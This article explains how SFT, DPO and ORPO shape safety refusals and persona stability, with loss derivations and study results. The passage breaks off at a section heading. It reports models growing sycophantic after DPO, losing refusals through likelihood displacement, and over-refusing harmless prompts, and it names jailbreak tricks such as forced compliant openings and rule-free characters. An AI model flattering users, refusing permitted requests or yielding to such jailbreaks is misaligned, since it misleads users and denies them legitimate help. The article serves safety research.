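# ORPO, DPO and supervised fine-tuning compared: how far safety behaviour generalises and how stable the persona stays

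## What are the three methods, and what is being compared?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), direct preference optimisation (DPO) and odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) are methods used after a language model's initial training on text to change how it answers. Developers use them to make a model follow instructions, to improve its writing or mathematics, and to teach it to refuse harmful requests. SFT trains the model to reproduce good answers. DPO and ORPO train it on preference pairs, each made up of a better and a worse answer to the same prompt.

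The comparison covers two properties of the trained model. The first is whether a model that refuses the harmful requests in its training data also refuses new kinds of harmful request. The second is whether the model keeps the same character after further training on, say, school arithmetic.

### From raw text to a chat model

A chat model starts with pre-training, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) over an enormous body of text. Pre-training for Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, used up to 5.9 trillion tokens (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, *Olmo 3*, 2025). The resulting base model has absorbed a great deal of knowledge, but it only continues text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions.

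*How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of multilingual safety training, compares models across training stages. It reports that the models almost never refused before instruction tuning and refused reliably after it. The tuning also made them refuse harmless requests more often.

That tuning usually begins with SFT. Developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to produce those answers. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages of training, describes pre-training as giving the model knowledge and SFT as giving it form. The next stage uses judgements of answer quality. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI applied to GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), people compare the model's answers, a separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning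 trains the chat model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. A penalty keeps the chat model from moving too far from its SFT version. Many newer recipes add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or use it instead of RLHF. In this method a program checks whether the answer is right, so there is no need to model human preferences.

Safety data can be used in either SFT or preference training. In SFT, the model learns to copy example refusals. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, used a mixture of 4,000 prompts from the safety dataset BeaverTails and 16,000 ordinary instructions. In preference training, a refusal is labelled as the better answer in a pair and a harmful reply as the worse one.

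Two teams that both use DPO for safety can get different models if their example refusals come from different sources. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe two attempts at building refusal pairs for Index-1.9B, a small model from the Chinese video company Bilibili, in *Index SLM Technical Report*. They first used refusals written by people. The SFT model gave these refusals a low probability, and training towards them inflated the refusal rate and made the model forget other skills. They then switched to refusals that the model itself produced under a special system prompt, and report that these side effects went away.

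### The three methods on one example

In an invented example, a user asks how to get into a neighbour's email account without her noticing. The chosen answer is a refusal that also suggests the provider's recovery page for anyone locked out of their own account. The rejected answer explains how to set up a fake login page and what message would get her to click on it.

In SFT, the model sees the prompt and the refusal, but never the rejected answer, the phishing guide. Training raises the probability of each token of the refusal, given the tokens before it. This does not necessarily make the phishing guide less likely. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), who introduced ORPO, fine-tuned a small model, OPT-350M, on only the chosen answers from a public preference dataset, and found that the probability of the rejected answers rose too. They attribute this to SFT moving the model towards a whole domain,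 here dialogue, which includes the rejected answers as much as the chosen ones. The effect could well be smaller where the two answers differ as much as a refusal and a phishing guide.

DPO uses both answers and a reference model, which is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, normally the SFT version. Training compares each answer's probability with its probability under the frozen copy, and widens the gap between the refusal's relative gain and the phishing guide's. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived this procedure from the RLHF objective. Its practical advantage was that it needed neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning.

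DPO training scores alone are poor evidence of safety, because a wide gap between the chosen and rejected answers does not guarantee a refusal in use. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes three failed attempts at safety DPO on a small Brazilian-Portuguese model. In one of them, the model learned to separate the chosen from the rejected answers almost perfectly, but its freely generated answers did not change at all. The developers attribute this to DPO's training score comparing two fixed texts, whereas the model's behaviour depends on the first token it generates. With a small dataset and a strong tendency to comply, that token can stay the same. They went back to SFT on safety data. This is one model of about a billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence of how often DPO fails.

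ORPO combines SFT and the contrasting in a single step. The model learns to reproduce the refusal as in SFT, while a second term penalises it when the odds of the phishing guide are high relative to those of the refusal. Hong and colleagues deliberately kept this penalty weak. They also dropped the frozen reference model and the separate round of SFT that DPO normally needs beforehand. That saves memory, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, argues that it loses nothing, since the SFT half already anchors the model to reasonable text. It is less clear that the SFT half anchors the model as firmly as a reference model would, and much of the disagreement over ORPO depends on this question.

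### Who uses them now

Almost all post-training includes SFT. DPO, introduced in May 2023, is still used but is no longer a standard stage. Ettinger and colleagues trained Olmo 3's reasoning models with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and observed that most recent open models of this kind use only some of those stages. They kept DPO largely because it improved reasoning, with reinforcement learning producing larger gains after DPO than directly after SFT. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes a final stage of online DPO after reinforcement learning, in which the model being trained generates the answers and a reward model scores them.

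Other developers leave DPO out. NVIDIA's recipe in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) trains with verifiable rewards and then adds a separate RLHF stage, and its successor in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) adds distillation from several teacher models. The smaller models in *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) and *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) were trained with only SFT and verifiable rewards. The Mellum 2 developers say a reward model would only add noise, because a program can check the answer to every prompt in their data. *What Broke & Why* also describes preference tuning as a step that reasoning and agent projects often skip.

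None of these recipes includes ORPO, although it is easy to try because Hugging Face's TRL, a widely used training library, has a ready-made ORPO trainer. The method also appears in research such as *From Baselines to Preferences* (2026), which compares it with DPO for classifying mental-health texts. The safety evidence on ORPO therefore comes from academic experiments on fairly small models, with no large deployed system to check it against.

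### Safety that carries over

Safety behaviour generalises when a model refuses harmful requests unlike those in its training data and still answers harmless ones. Without the second condition, a model that refused everything would look perfect.

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025) measure generalisation using in-distribution prompts, which come from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution prompts, which come from elsewhere. A judge model decides whether each answer is at least as good as a reference answer, and the score is the share of answers that pass. The generalisation gap is the in-distribution score minus the out-of-distribution score. A gap near zero is good only if both scores are high, because a model that fails on both kinds of prompt also has a gap near zero.

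Such comparisons use several rates, including the false acceptance rate, which is the share of harmful prompts that a model answers when it should refuse. Janiak and colleagues' DPO model had a rate of 1.9% on prompts from its training source and 12.6% on prompts from BeaverTails, a different source. Over-refusal is the opposite error, refusing a harmless request because it looks harmful, such as a question about how to kill a computer process.

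Attack success rate is the share of harmful prompts that get a harmful answer, usually when the prompts are disguised using techniques called jailbreaks. Some jailbreaks tell the model to open with "Sure, I am happy to help!" or to play a character who has no rules, and others remove the vowels or translate the request into Zulu. Two prompt collections, StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak, recur in this literature. A third, XSTest, contains harmless prompts that look dangerous.

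Reducing one kind of error often increases the other, so measuring only attack success can be misleading. When Nguyen and colleagues used SFT to train the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on their safety mixture, attack success on StrongREJECT fell from 65.5% to 34.3%, but refusals of XSTest's harmless prompts rose from 6.0% to 59.6%.

A model can have a low attack success rate without refusing often. Without safety fine-tuning, the base model in that experiment gave harmful answers to only 55.5% of WildJailbreak's prompts, presumably because some of its output was too muddled or off-topic to count as harmful. The rates also depend on how answers are judged. Nguyen and colleagues used the classifier LlamaGuard to detect harmful answers and a list of stock phrases to detect refusals, while Janiak and colleagues used a much larger general-purpose model with written criteria. Percentages from different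 studies are therefore not directly comparable, and it is safer to compare methods within one study.

### A persona that stays put

A model's persona is the set of traits it shows across conversations, such as how flattering, honest or manipulative it is. Persona drift is a change in those traits that the training was not meant to cause. For example, Olmo 3's training was not meant to teach flattery, but *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) finds that the 7-billion-parameter version's rate of sycophantic agreement with the user more than doubles after the DPO stage and remains elevated through the reinforcement learning that follows. The DPO data included 125,000 pairs that contrasted a large model's answers with a small model's. Training on those pairs alone led to more sycophantic agreement than training on the pairs that GPT-4.1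 had judged.

Researchers usually measure drift with a questionnaire. In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) use items on the "Dark Triad" of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy, and record the probability that a model gives the answer typical of each trait before and after further training. The method is easy to run and repeat but narrow, as Vennemeyer and colleagues acknowledge. A model could become as sycophantic as Olmo 3 did without any change in its Dark Triad score.

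A model can have a stable persona without robust refusals. Vennemeyer and colleagues took a version of Llama 3.1 8B that already refused harmful requests and trained it on harmless school mathematics, using six training objectives. One of these, KL-regularised fine-tuning, penalises the model for moving its output distribution away from the reference model's. It produced no measurable persona drift, but it had the highest average attack success rate of the six, at 11.5% compared with 8.5% for plain supervised fine-tuning.

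The evidence is weaker for the reverse case, in which a model resists attacks but its persona drifts, because the drift is clear but the robustness is debatable. Inoculation prompting is SFT in which some training prompts explicitly ask for an unwanted behaviour, so that the model does not learn it as a default. Vennemeyer and colleagues report that it slowed the growth in attack success as training went on, while Dark Triad scores rose about as much as under SFT. But attack success on the mathematics data averaged 10.1% over all the amounts of training they tried, which is no improvement on SFT.

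These experiments also differ in how much of the model they alter. Vennemeyer and colleagues used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them. For a layer with a 4,096 by 4,096 grid of weights, about 16.8 million numbers, LoRA at their chosen rank of 16 adds the product of two thin grids, 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, which hold about 131,000 numbers in total. For GPT-3, *LoRA* (2021) reports up to 10,000 times fewer trainable parameters than full fine-tuning. Nguyen and colleagues retrained all the weights, starting from base models. A result from one setting may not hold in the other, particularly if it concerns what happens to the weights.

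The published results on ORPO conflict. Janiak and colleagues rank it last for safety among the alignment methods they compared, while Nguyen and colleagues found that it had the lowest attack success rate on every model they tested.

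## What does each method's loss function push the model to do?

A loss function turns the probabilities that a model gives to a training example into one number. Training makes that number smaller by adjusting the weights, using the gradient of the loss to determine which direction to move each one. Comparing the three losses shows what each method rewards and also what it leaves unconstrained, which may matter just as much for safety.

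In the formulas below, $x$ is a prompt, $y_w$ is the chosen answer ($w$ for "winner") and $y_l$ is the rejected one ($l$ for "loser"). $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives the answer $y$ to $x$. It equals the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Logarithms are natural, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1.

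### SFT raises the chosen answer

For a chosen answer with $m$ tokens, the SFT loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before it. Some papers leave out the $1/m$ and use the sum. The loss is zero when the model is certain of every token, and it grows without limit as any of them becomes improbable.

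The model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. A training step raises the score of the correct token in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is that token's current probability, and lowers the score of every other token in proportion to its own probability. The updates are therefore largest when the correct token is still unlikely, and they shrink as the model learns it.

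The supervised fine-tuning loss does not include the rejected answer, so training lowers the probability of that answer's tokens only as it does for all tokens that compete with the chosen answer's. Learning features that both answers share can outweigh this effect and make the rejected answer more likely, as in the experiment by Hong and colleagues.

### DPO widens a gap

Rafailov and colleagues start from the objective that RLHF maximises, which is the average reward $r(x,y)$ of the model's answers minus a penalty. The penalty is a constant $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the answers the model gives, and it is zero when the two models agree exactly. The best possible model under this objective is

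$$\pi^* = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}\; e^{\,r/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

This is the reference model with high-reward answers made more likely. $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing it would mean summing over every possible answer, so the formula is hard to use directly.

The trick is to solve it for the reward, which gives $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of choices between two options, sets the probability that people prefer $y_w$ to $y_l$ at $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$. Both rewards contain the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, so it cancels in the subtraction. DPO's loss is the negative logarithm of what is left, with the model in training taking the place of $\pi^*$. Let $\hat r_w$ be the value of $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for the chosen answer and $\hat r_l$ its value for the rejected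 one. The loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(\hat r_w - \hat r_l)$$

The two values act as implicit rewards. The gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(\hat r_l - \hat r_w)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

The bracketed term in DPO's gradient raises the chosen answer's log-probability and lowers the rejected one's, with equal weight on each. The factor in front of it is large when the implicit rewards rank the pair wrongly, and it shrinks as the chosen answer's reward rises relative to the rejected one's. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without this factor can cause the model to degenerate.

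A higher $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the reference. At the start of training the two models are identical, so $\sigma(\hat r_l - \hat r_w)$ is 0.5 for every pair. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a common setting, the ratio between the two answers' probabilities has to change by a factor of about 3.5 billion before that value falls to 0.1, which over a 200-token answer is about 12% per token. With $\beta$ at 0.5, a factor of 81 is enough. DPO at a low $\beta$ therefore keeps pushing the two answers' probabilities apart long after the model has their order right.

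### ORPO adds a weak contrast to SFT

ORPO uses an answer's probability per token, which is the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

$$P_\theta(y \mid x) = \exp\!\left(\frac{1}{m}\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right)$$

*RainbowPO* (2024), which puts several preference losses into one framework, describes this as a form of length regularisation. The odds of an answer are $P/(1-P)$, so a probability of 0.75 gives odds of 3. The loss has two parts:

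$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{OR}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{OR}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\log \frac{\text{odds}_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\text{odds}_\theta(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Without length normalisation, using the odds instead of the probability would make almost no difference. A 100-token answer in which every token has a probability of 0.5 has a total probability of about $8 \times 10^{-31}$, so $1-P$ is practically 1 and the odds are practically equal to the probability. With normalisation, $P$ for the same answer is 0.5.

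Hong and colleagues chose an odds ratio over a probability ratio to suppress the rejected answer more gently. If the chosen answer has a probability of 0.6 and the rejected one 0.4, the odds ratio is already 2.25. For the probability ratio to reach 2.25, the rejected answer's probability would have to fall to 0.27. When they trained with each ratio, the probability ratio quickly drove the rejected answers' log-probability below −4, whereas the odds ratio did so only after the model had started to overfit.

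The gradient of the preference term is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{OR}} = -\frac{1}{1 + \text{OR}}\left[\frac{\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{1 - P_\theta(y_w \mid x)} - \frac{\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{1 - P_\theta(y_l \mid x)}\right]$$

where OR is the odds ratio. The original paper prints this without the leading minus sign. As in DPO, the factor in front is large when the model prefers the wrong answer and approaches zero as it comes to prefer the right one. The denominators are particular to ORPO. Hong and colleagues write that they amplify the gradient when an answer's probability is low, but it is the other way round: $1/(1-P)$ is close to 1 for an unlikely answer and reaches 10 at a probability of 0.9.

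The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the contrast contributes to the loss. Hong and colleagues used 0.1 for Mistral 7B, 0.2 for Llama 2 7B and 0.25 for the smaller Phi-2.

### One pair with one-token answers

Suppose the chosen and rejected answers are single tokens with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and all other tokens have negligible probability. The SFT loss is $-\log 0.6 = 0.511$. The odds are 1.5 and 0.667, so their ratio is 2.25 and ORPO's preference loss is $-\log(2.25/3.25) = 0.368$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, this adds only 0.037 to ORPO's total loss. If DPO's reference model has the same two probabilities and $\beta = 0.1$, the DPO loss starts at $\log 2 = 0.693$.

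If both probabilities halve, half of their total goes to other tokens. In another case, the rejected answer falls to 0.1 while the chosen one stays at 0.3.

| Chosen / rejected / other | SFT loss | DPO loss | ORPO preference term, before weighting | ORPO total, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 / 0.4 / 0 | 0.511 | 0.693 | 0.368 | 0.548 |
| 0.3 / 0.2 / 0.5 | 1.204 | 0.693 | 0.460 | 1.250 |
| 0.3 / 0.1 / 0.6 | 1.204 | 0.659 | 0.231 | 1.227 |

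DPO's loss does not change when both answers lose half their probability. In the last row the loss has improved, although the model now gives the chosen answer half as often as before and usually gives an answer that is neither the chosen nor the rejected one. ORPO's SFT term heavily penalises the same change.

The gradients differ in the same way. At the starting point, DPO pushes the chosen answer's log-probability up and the rejected one's down, each with a gradient of 0.05. ORPO pushes the chosen answer's up with a gradient of 1.077, of which 1 comes from SFT, and the rejected one's down with a gradient of 0.051. Optimisers rescale gradients, so their sizes can't be compared across methods, but the ratios within each method can. At this $\lambda$, ORPO is mostly SFT, and it pushes the chosen answer up about 21 times as strongly as it pushes the rejected one down.

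A higher $\lambda$ changes this balance. Hong and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, with three settings. At 0.1, the chosen answers became more likely, but the rejected ones did not become less likely. At 0.5, the chosen answers became more likely and the rejected ones less likely. At 1.0, both became less likely while the gap between them grew, which DPO's loss also permits. The model trained at 1.0 was also worse at mathematics, reasoning and extracting information, though better at role play and questions about the humanities. In their earlier test at 1.0, on the much smaller OPT-350M and a different dataset, the chosen answers became more likely, as they do under SFT. So whether the SFT term keeps the chosen answers from becoming less likely depends on $\lambda$, and probably on the model and data too.

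### Where the lost probability goes

Preference training can succeed even as the probability of the chosen answers falls. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this fall "likelihood displacement". The paper calls it benign if the probability moves to equally good answers, such as a differently worded refusal, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

Earlier researchers had blamed displacement on limited model capacity, long answers or the preceding round of SFT. Razin and colleagues removed most of these complications by training with DPO on a single prompt at a time, with one-token chosen and rejected answers. Each prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement. Displacement still occurred in every run. When Llama 3 8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", its probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, but the probability shifted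 largely to other spellings of "yes". The result was worse when the two answers had similar meanings. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", its probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most.

An invented example shows how this can happen. A model computes a token's score by multiplying an internal state, which depends on the prompt, by the token's vector. Suppose each vector is a single number that expresses agreement, with −2 for "Never", −1 for "No" and +1 for "Yes". To widen the gap between "No" and "Never", training has to increase the internal state. Increasing it by 1 lowers the score of "Never" by 2 and the score of "No" by 1, but raises the score of "Yes" by 1. The gap widens as intended, but the model's answer can flip from "No" to "Yes".

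In a real model, training also adjusts the token vectors, which pushes up the probability of "No". Razin and colleagues prove that the probability of a one-token chosen answer cannot fall if only these vectors change and the model's internal representation of the prompt stays fixed. Displacement therefore comes from changes to that representation.

For longer answers they derive a measure of similarity between the two answers, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

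$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \lVert H_w \rVert^2$$

$H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the model's internal states over the tokens of the chosen and the rejected answer. A high score means that the model represents the two answers similarly. Three models were each trained on groups of 512 preference pairs, sorted by score. In all three, training on higher-scoring groups lowered the probability of the chosen answers more, while training on the lowest-scoring groups raised it. The number of characters that differ between the two answers did not predict displacement.

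### How DPO can weaken refusals

The safety experiment in the same paper used Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, two chat models that already refused most harmful requests. Each model wrote two answers to every unsafe prompt in SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of requests that a model should refuse. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or a non-refusal. If only one answer was a refusal, it became the preferred answer. Otherwise, a reward model chose between them. Razin and colleagues then trained each model on its own pairs with DPO.

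On the training prompts, Gemma's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. The training data contained nothing about being helpful, so a competing goal of helpfulness doesn't explain the drop.

In over 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals. Such a pair contains hardly any information about whether to refuse, and the DPO loss pushes the model to make one refusal less likely and the other more likely, even though it represents the two very similarly. Training separately on pairs with two harmful answers did similar damage.

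Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop and raised the refusal rate. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results. Adding an SFT term to the DPO loss also prevented the drop but raised refusals less. Training on human-labelled answers from a varied set of models, instead of the model's own answers, caused no displacement.

This is good evidence that DPO can reduce refusals, since the cause is well isolated, but weaker evidence that it usually does. A developer who pairs a clear refusal with a clearly harmful answer, as in the neighbour's email account example, avoids most of the problem. The risk is greatest for developers who generate both answers from a model that already refuses most of the time, a natural choice in a second or third round of safety training.

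Razin and colleagues prove, for a simplified model trained on one pair, that an SFT term with weight $c$ adds $c\,\lVert \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) \rVert^2$ to the rate at which the chosen answer's log-probability increases. This is never negative, so the term always helps, although it may be too small to outweigh the displacement. ORPO's loss includes an SFT term, and a $\lambda$ of 0.1 gives it ten times the weight of the contrast. That ought to make displacement rare, and Hong and colleagues' results at that setting are consistent with this. But Razin and colleagues did not test ORPO, and list it among the methods for future work.

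*DPO-Shift* (2025) finds that the average probability of the chosen answers falls on test data as well as on training data. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points to spillover, in which an update for one pair changes the probabilities of related answers in other pairs. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes much of the fall to a few outlier tokens whose probability collapses, and finds that a regularisation term targeting them keeps the probability of the chosen answers roughly level under DPO. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) returns to the derivation and looks for divergences other than KL that would yield a DPO-like loss without displacement.

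Researchers disagree somewhat about whether to discard the troublesome pairs. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) argues for keeping them and training on pairs in a planned order. On Llama 3 8B, its method, MixDPO, outperformed both DPO with an added SFT term and DPOP, which adds a penalty when the chosen answer falls below its starting probability. That comparison used UltraFeedback and measured general answer quality, so it does not overturn the advice to filter safety data. Displacement also causes problems outside safety. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several studies in which DPO made models worse at mathematics and reasoning, where only a few answers are correct and lost probability is likely to go to wrong ones.

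### When the chosen answer is worse on another count

Displacement concerns answers outside the preference pair, but Liu and Yan (2026) study a problem within it in *When Scores Conflict with Preferences*. The chosen answer may be better by the annotators' standard but worse by another, such as length, correctness or safety. They call such an example a conflict pair and the resulting decline on the other standard "constraint drift", which is not necessarily connected to persona drift.

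Their argument is that, for small training steps, each conflict pair pushes the model towards the costlier answer and each of the remaining pairs pushes it back. Which side wins depends on how many pairs there are on each side and how large the differences in cost are. They estimate the balance before training as

$$\rho^*_{\text{eq}} = \frac{(1-p_c)\,\overline{|\Delta c|}_{\text{match}}}{p_c\,\overline{\Delta c}_{\text{conf}}}$$

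Here $p_c$ is the share of conflict pairs, and the barred terms are the average cost differences in the matching and the conflict pairs. A value below 1 predicts drift. If the average differences were equal, the value would be 0.75 for a dataset with 57% conflict pairs and 39 for one with 2.5%.

Liu and Yan tested this by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with DPO on six datasets. In one, built from school mathematics problems, the preferred explanation was the more detailed one, and in 71% of pairs it had the wrong answer. The expected rate of wrong answers rose from 36.3% to 42.2% after training on all the pairs, but fell to 22.5% when they removed the conflict pairs. Removing them also eliminated most of what the model would have learned about the preference, so their own method, CoDPO, gives conflict pairs less weight and adjusts the target gap during training. It is hard to judge how much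 CoDPO helps, because its increase of 8.2 percentage points on this dataset lies between the two figures the paper reports for ordinary DPO, 5.9 in one table and 12.9 in another.

The safety dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, served as a control. Answers in each pair were ranked by helpfulness, and a safety score was the other standard. Only 2.5% were conflict pairs, and the expected safety cost fell only slightly, from 0.4956 to 0.4928. This shows that DPO on preference data does not necessarily make a model less safe when the two standards mostly agree. The control does not test the harder case, in which the more helpful answer is often the more dangerous one.

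The paper's measure of drift also misses any probability that moves to a third answer, because it divides each answer's probability by the total for the pair. The first two rows of the table above would get identical scores. A model could therefore show no constraint drift on a safety dataset while losing its refusals in the way Razin and colleagues describe.

### Three ways to hold a model in place

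Each of these problems depends partly on what keeps the model near its starting point. DPO uses a reference model, ORPO uses the SFT term in its loss, and KL-regularised fine-tuning uses an explicit penalty.

The reference model constrains training less in DPO than in RLHF, where the penalty for moving away from it covers every answer the model might give. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes DPO's constraint as implicit in the use of the reference model, and the loss evaluates that model only on the two answers in each pair. The reference model also affects only the size of each pair's gradient, because the direction depends on the log-probabilities of the model being trained.

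ORPO's SFT term trains the model to imitate the chosen answers in the data. This keeps the model near its starting point if those answers resemble what it would have said anyway, but pulls it away if they come from people or a different model. The term also doesn't constrain how the model distributes probability among the other answers. For example, if the chosen answer stayed at a probability of 0.6 while all of the rejected answer's 0.4 went to a third answer, ORPO's loss would fall.

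An explicit KL penalty compares the model's whole distribution with the reference model's. Applying it to the worked example requires giving the third answer some probability in the reference model, say 1%, with the other two sharing the remaining 99% in the same proportions as before. Halving the probabilities of those two then raises the KL divergence from zero to 1.64, a heavy penalty at any ordinary weight. But training computes the penalty only on the training prompts, so if these are all arithmetic problems, it does not directly constrain how the model answers a request for a phishing guide.

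Vennemeyer and colleagues found little persona drift with ORPO, and they favour the anchoring explanation. They suggest that the SFT term holds the model to the preferred answer while the contrast term sharpens the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable answers. But plain SFT has the same anchor, so any extra stability in ORPO must come from the contrast term, from the unsafe answers that only the preference methods train on, or from slower learning.

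The DPO loss they print has no reference model, and their ORPO loss compares log-probabilities where the original compares log-odds. These formulas may be shorthand, but if their code follows them, nothing in their DPO training kept the model close to a reference model, and the results are weak evidence about standard DPO. Their KL objective also subtracts the penalty where it should add it, which is presumably a misprint, since the text describes a constraint.

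### What the losses predict

The losses suggest that DPO should generalise better than SFT when the two responses in each pair are clearly distinct. Features that a refusal and a harmful answer share, such as topic and style, largely cancel in the comparison, so more of the training signal concerns the decision to refuse. SFT trains the model on the refusal together with everything else about the example, and the model may tie refusing to the wording of the training prompts. When the two responses are nearly identical, SFT should have the advantage, and DPO could leave the model less safe than it was before training.

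The explicit KL penalty should limit persona drift the most, at least on prompts like those in training, and should slow learning. DPO should drift more as training goes on, especially at a low $\beta$. The losses don't clearly predict how much ORPO will drift. It has no reference model, which suggests more drift than DPO, but it keeps the chosen answer's probability from falling, which suggests less.

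The most testable prediction is that ORPO with a $\lambda$ of around 0.1 and SFT will produce similar models, because their losses are so similar at that setting. The models should match closely in how far their refusals generalise and how much their persona shifts. A large difference would be hard to explain from the loss alone and would point to the training data, the number of steps or the starting model.

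## Which method's safety training carries over to new kinds of harmful request?

In two studies that gave SFT and DPO the same safety data, DPO had no consistent lead, so they don't clearly support the prediction that DPO's refusals carry over better than SFT's. An experiment by Janiak and colleagues seems to support it, because DPO did far better than both ORPO and SFT, but their SFT model had no safety training.

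### Four methods from one starting point

Janiak and colleagues published their experiment in March 2026 at the student research workshop of EACL, a computational linguistics conference. They started with a version of LLaMA-7B, a base model from 2023, that had already gone through SFT on general instructions from the AlpacaFarm dataset. They then trained a separate copy of it with each of DPO, ORPO, PPO and KTO. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is the reinforcement learning algorithm that RLHF usually relies on. KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation) learns from single answers labelled desirable or undesirable, so it doesn't need pairs of answers.

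All four methods used training data that mixed general instructions with about 10,800 safety examples from PKU-SafeRLHF. Each safety example paired a safe answer with an unsafe one, a format that should suit DPO.

The in-distribution test used 2,465 other prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF. The out-of-distribution tests used 700 prompts from BeaverTails and 1,000 from DataAdvisor. BeaverTails comes from the same research group as PKU-SafeRLHF, so it is probably closer to the training data than DataAdvisor is. Janiak and colleagues concede that it is hard to call any safety dataset out-of-distribution, because each one tries to cover every kind of harm. Their judge model agreed with human annotators on 98.4% of the safety judgements they checked.

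The results below are for a sampling temperature of 0.1, which makes the answers almost deterministic. The first four columns of figures are percentages, and the gaps are in percentage points.

| Method | False acceptance, PKU-SafeRLHF | False acceptance, BeaverTails | False acceptance, DataAdvisor | False refusals, ordinary prompts | Safety gap, BeaverTails | Safety gap, DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
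| SFT, no safety data | 17.4 | 57.9 | 91.4 | 1.1–1.3 | 27.1 | 48.8 |
| DPO | 1.9 | 12.6 | 2.6 | 0.4–2.2 | 7.7 | 0.0 |
| ORPO | 7.4 | 39.0 | 50.1 | 0.4–1.5 | 20.9 | 27.5 |
| PPO | 6.1 | 18.0 | 0.4 | 0.0–1.4 | 9.2 | −4.6 |
| KTO | 4.5 | 31.2 | 37.1 | 0.0–1.5 | 17.7 | 21.0 |

ORPO's false acceptance rate was about four times DPO's on familiar prompts and about 19 times DPO's on DataAdvisor. At temperature 1.0, ORPO was still the weakest of the four preference-trained models on all three sets.

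The safety gap, which is the generalisation gap in a combined safety score, understates how much safety falls on new kinds of harmful request. The score averages three pass rates: avoiding false acceptance, a broader harmlessness rating, and avoiding false refusals. On the familiar data, ORPO scored 92.6%, 91.0% and 98.5%, an average of 94.0%. On BeaverTails it scored 61.0%, 59.6% and 98.8%, an average of 73.1%, so the gap is 20.9 points. The false-refusal results come from separate sets of ordinary instructions and barely change, so including them makes the gap smaller. ORPO's false acceptance rate alone rose by 31.6 points.

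The low rates of false refusal also can't rule out over-refusal of the kind that XSTest measures, because they were measured on ordinary instructions, which rarely sound dangerous. PPO training may involve a trade-off between safety and over-refusal. Janiak and colleagues had to limit how far the PPO model moved from its SFT version because false refusals rose steeply beyond a certain point.

Even DPO's safety behaviour carried over only partly. Janiak and colleagues also measured whether a refusal matched the reference answer in offering safe alternatives or guidance. DPO's score fell from 90.0% on familiar prompts to about 56% on each of the unfamiliar sets, and ORPO's fell from 65.6% to 22.0% on BeaverTails and 10.6% on DataAdvisor. Some of the drop on DataAdvisor could reflect a stricter standard, since its reference answers are unusually detailed.

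### Is ORPO's SFT term to blame?

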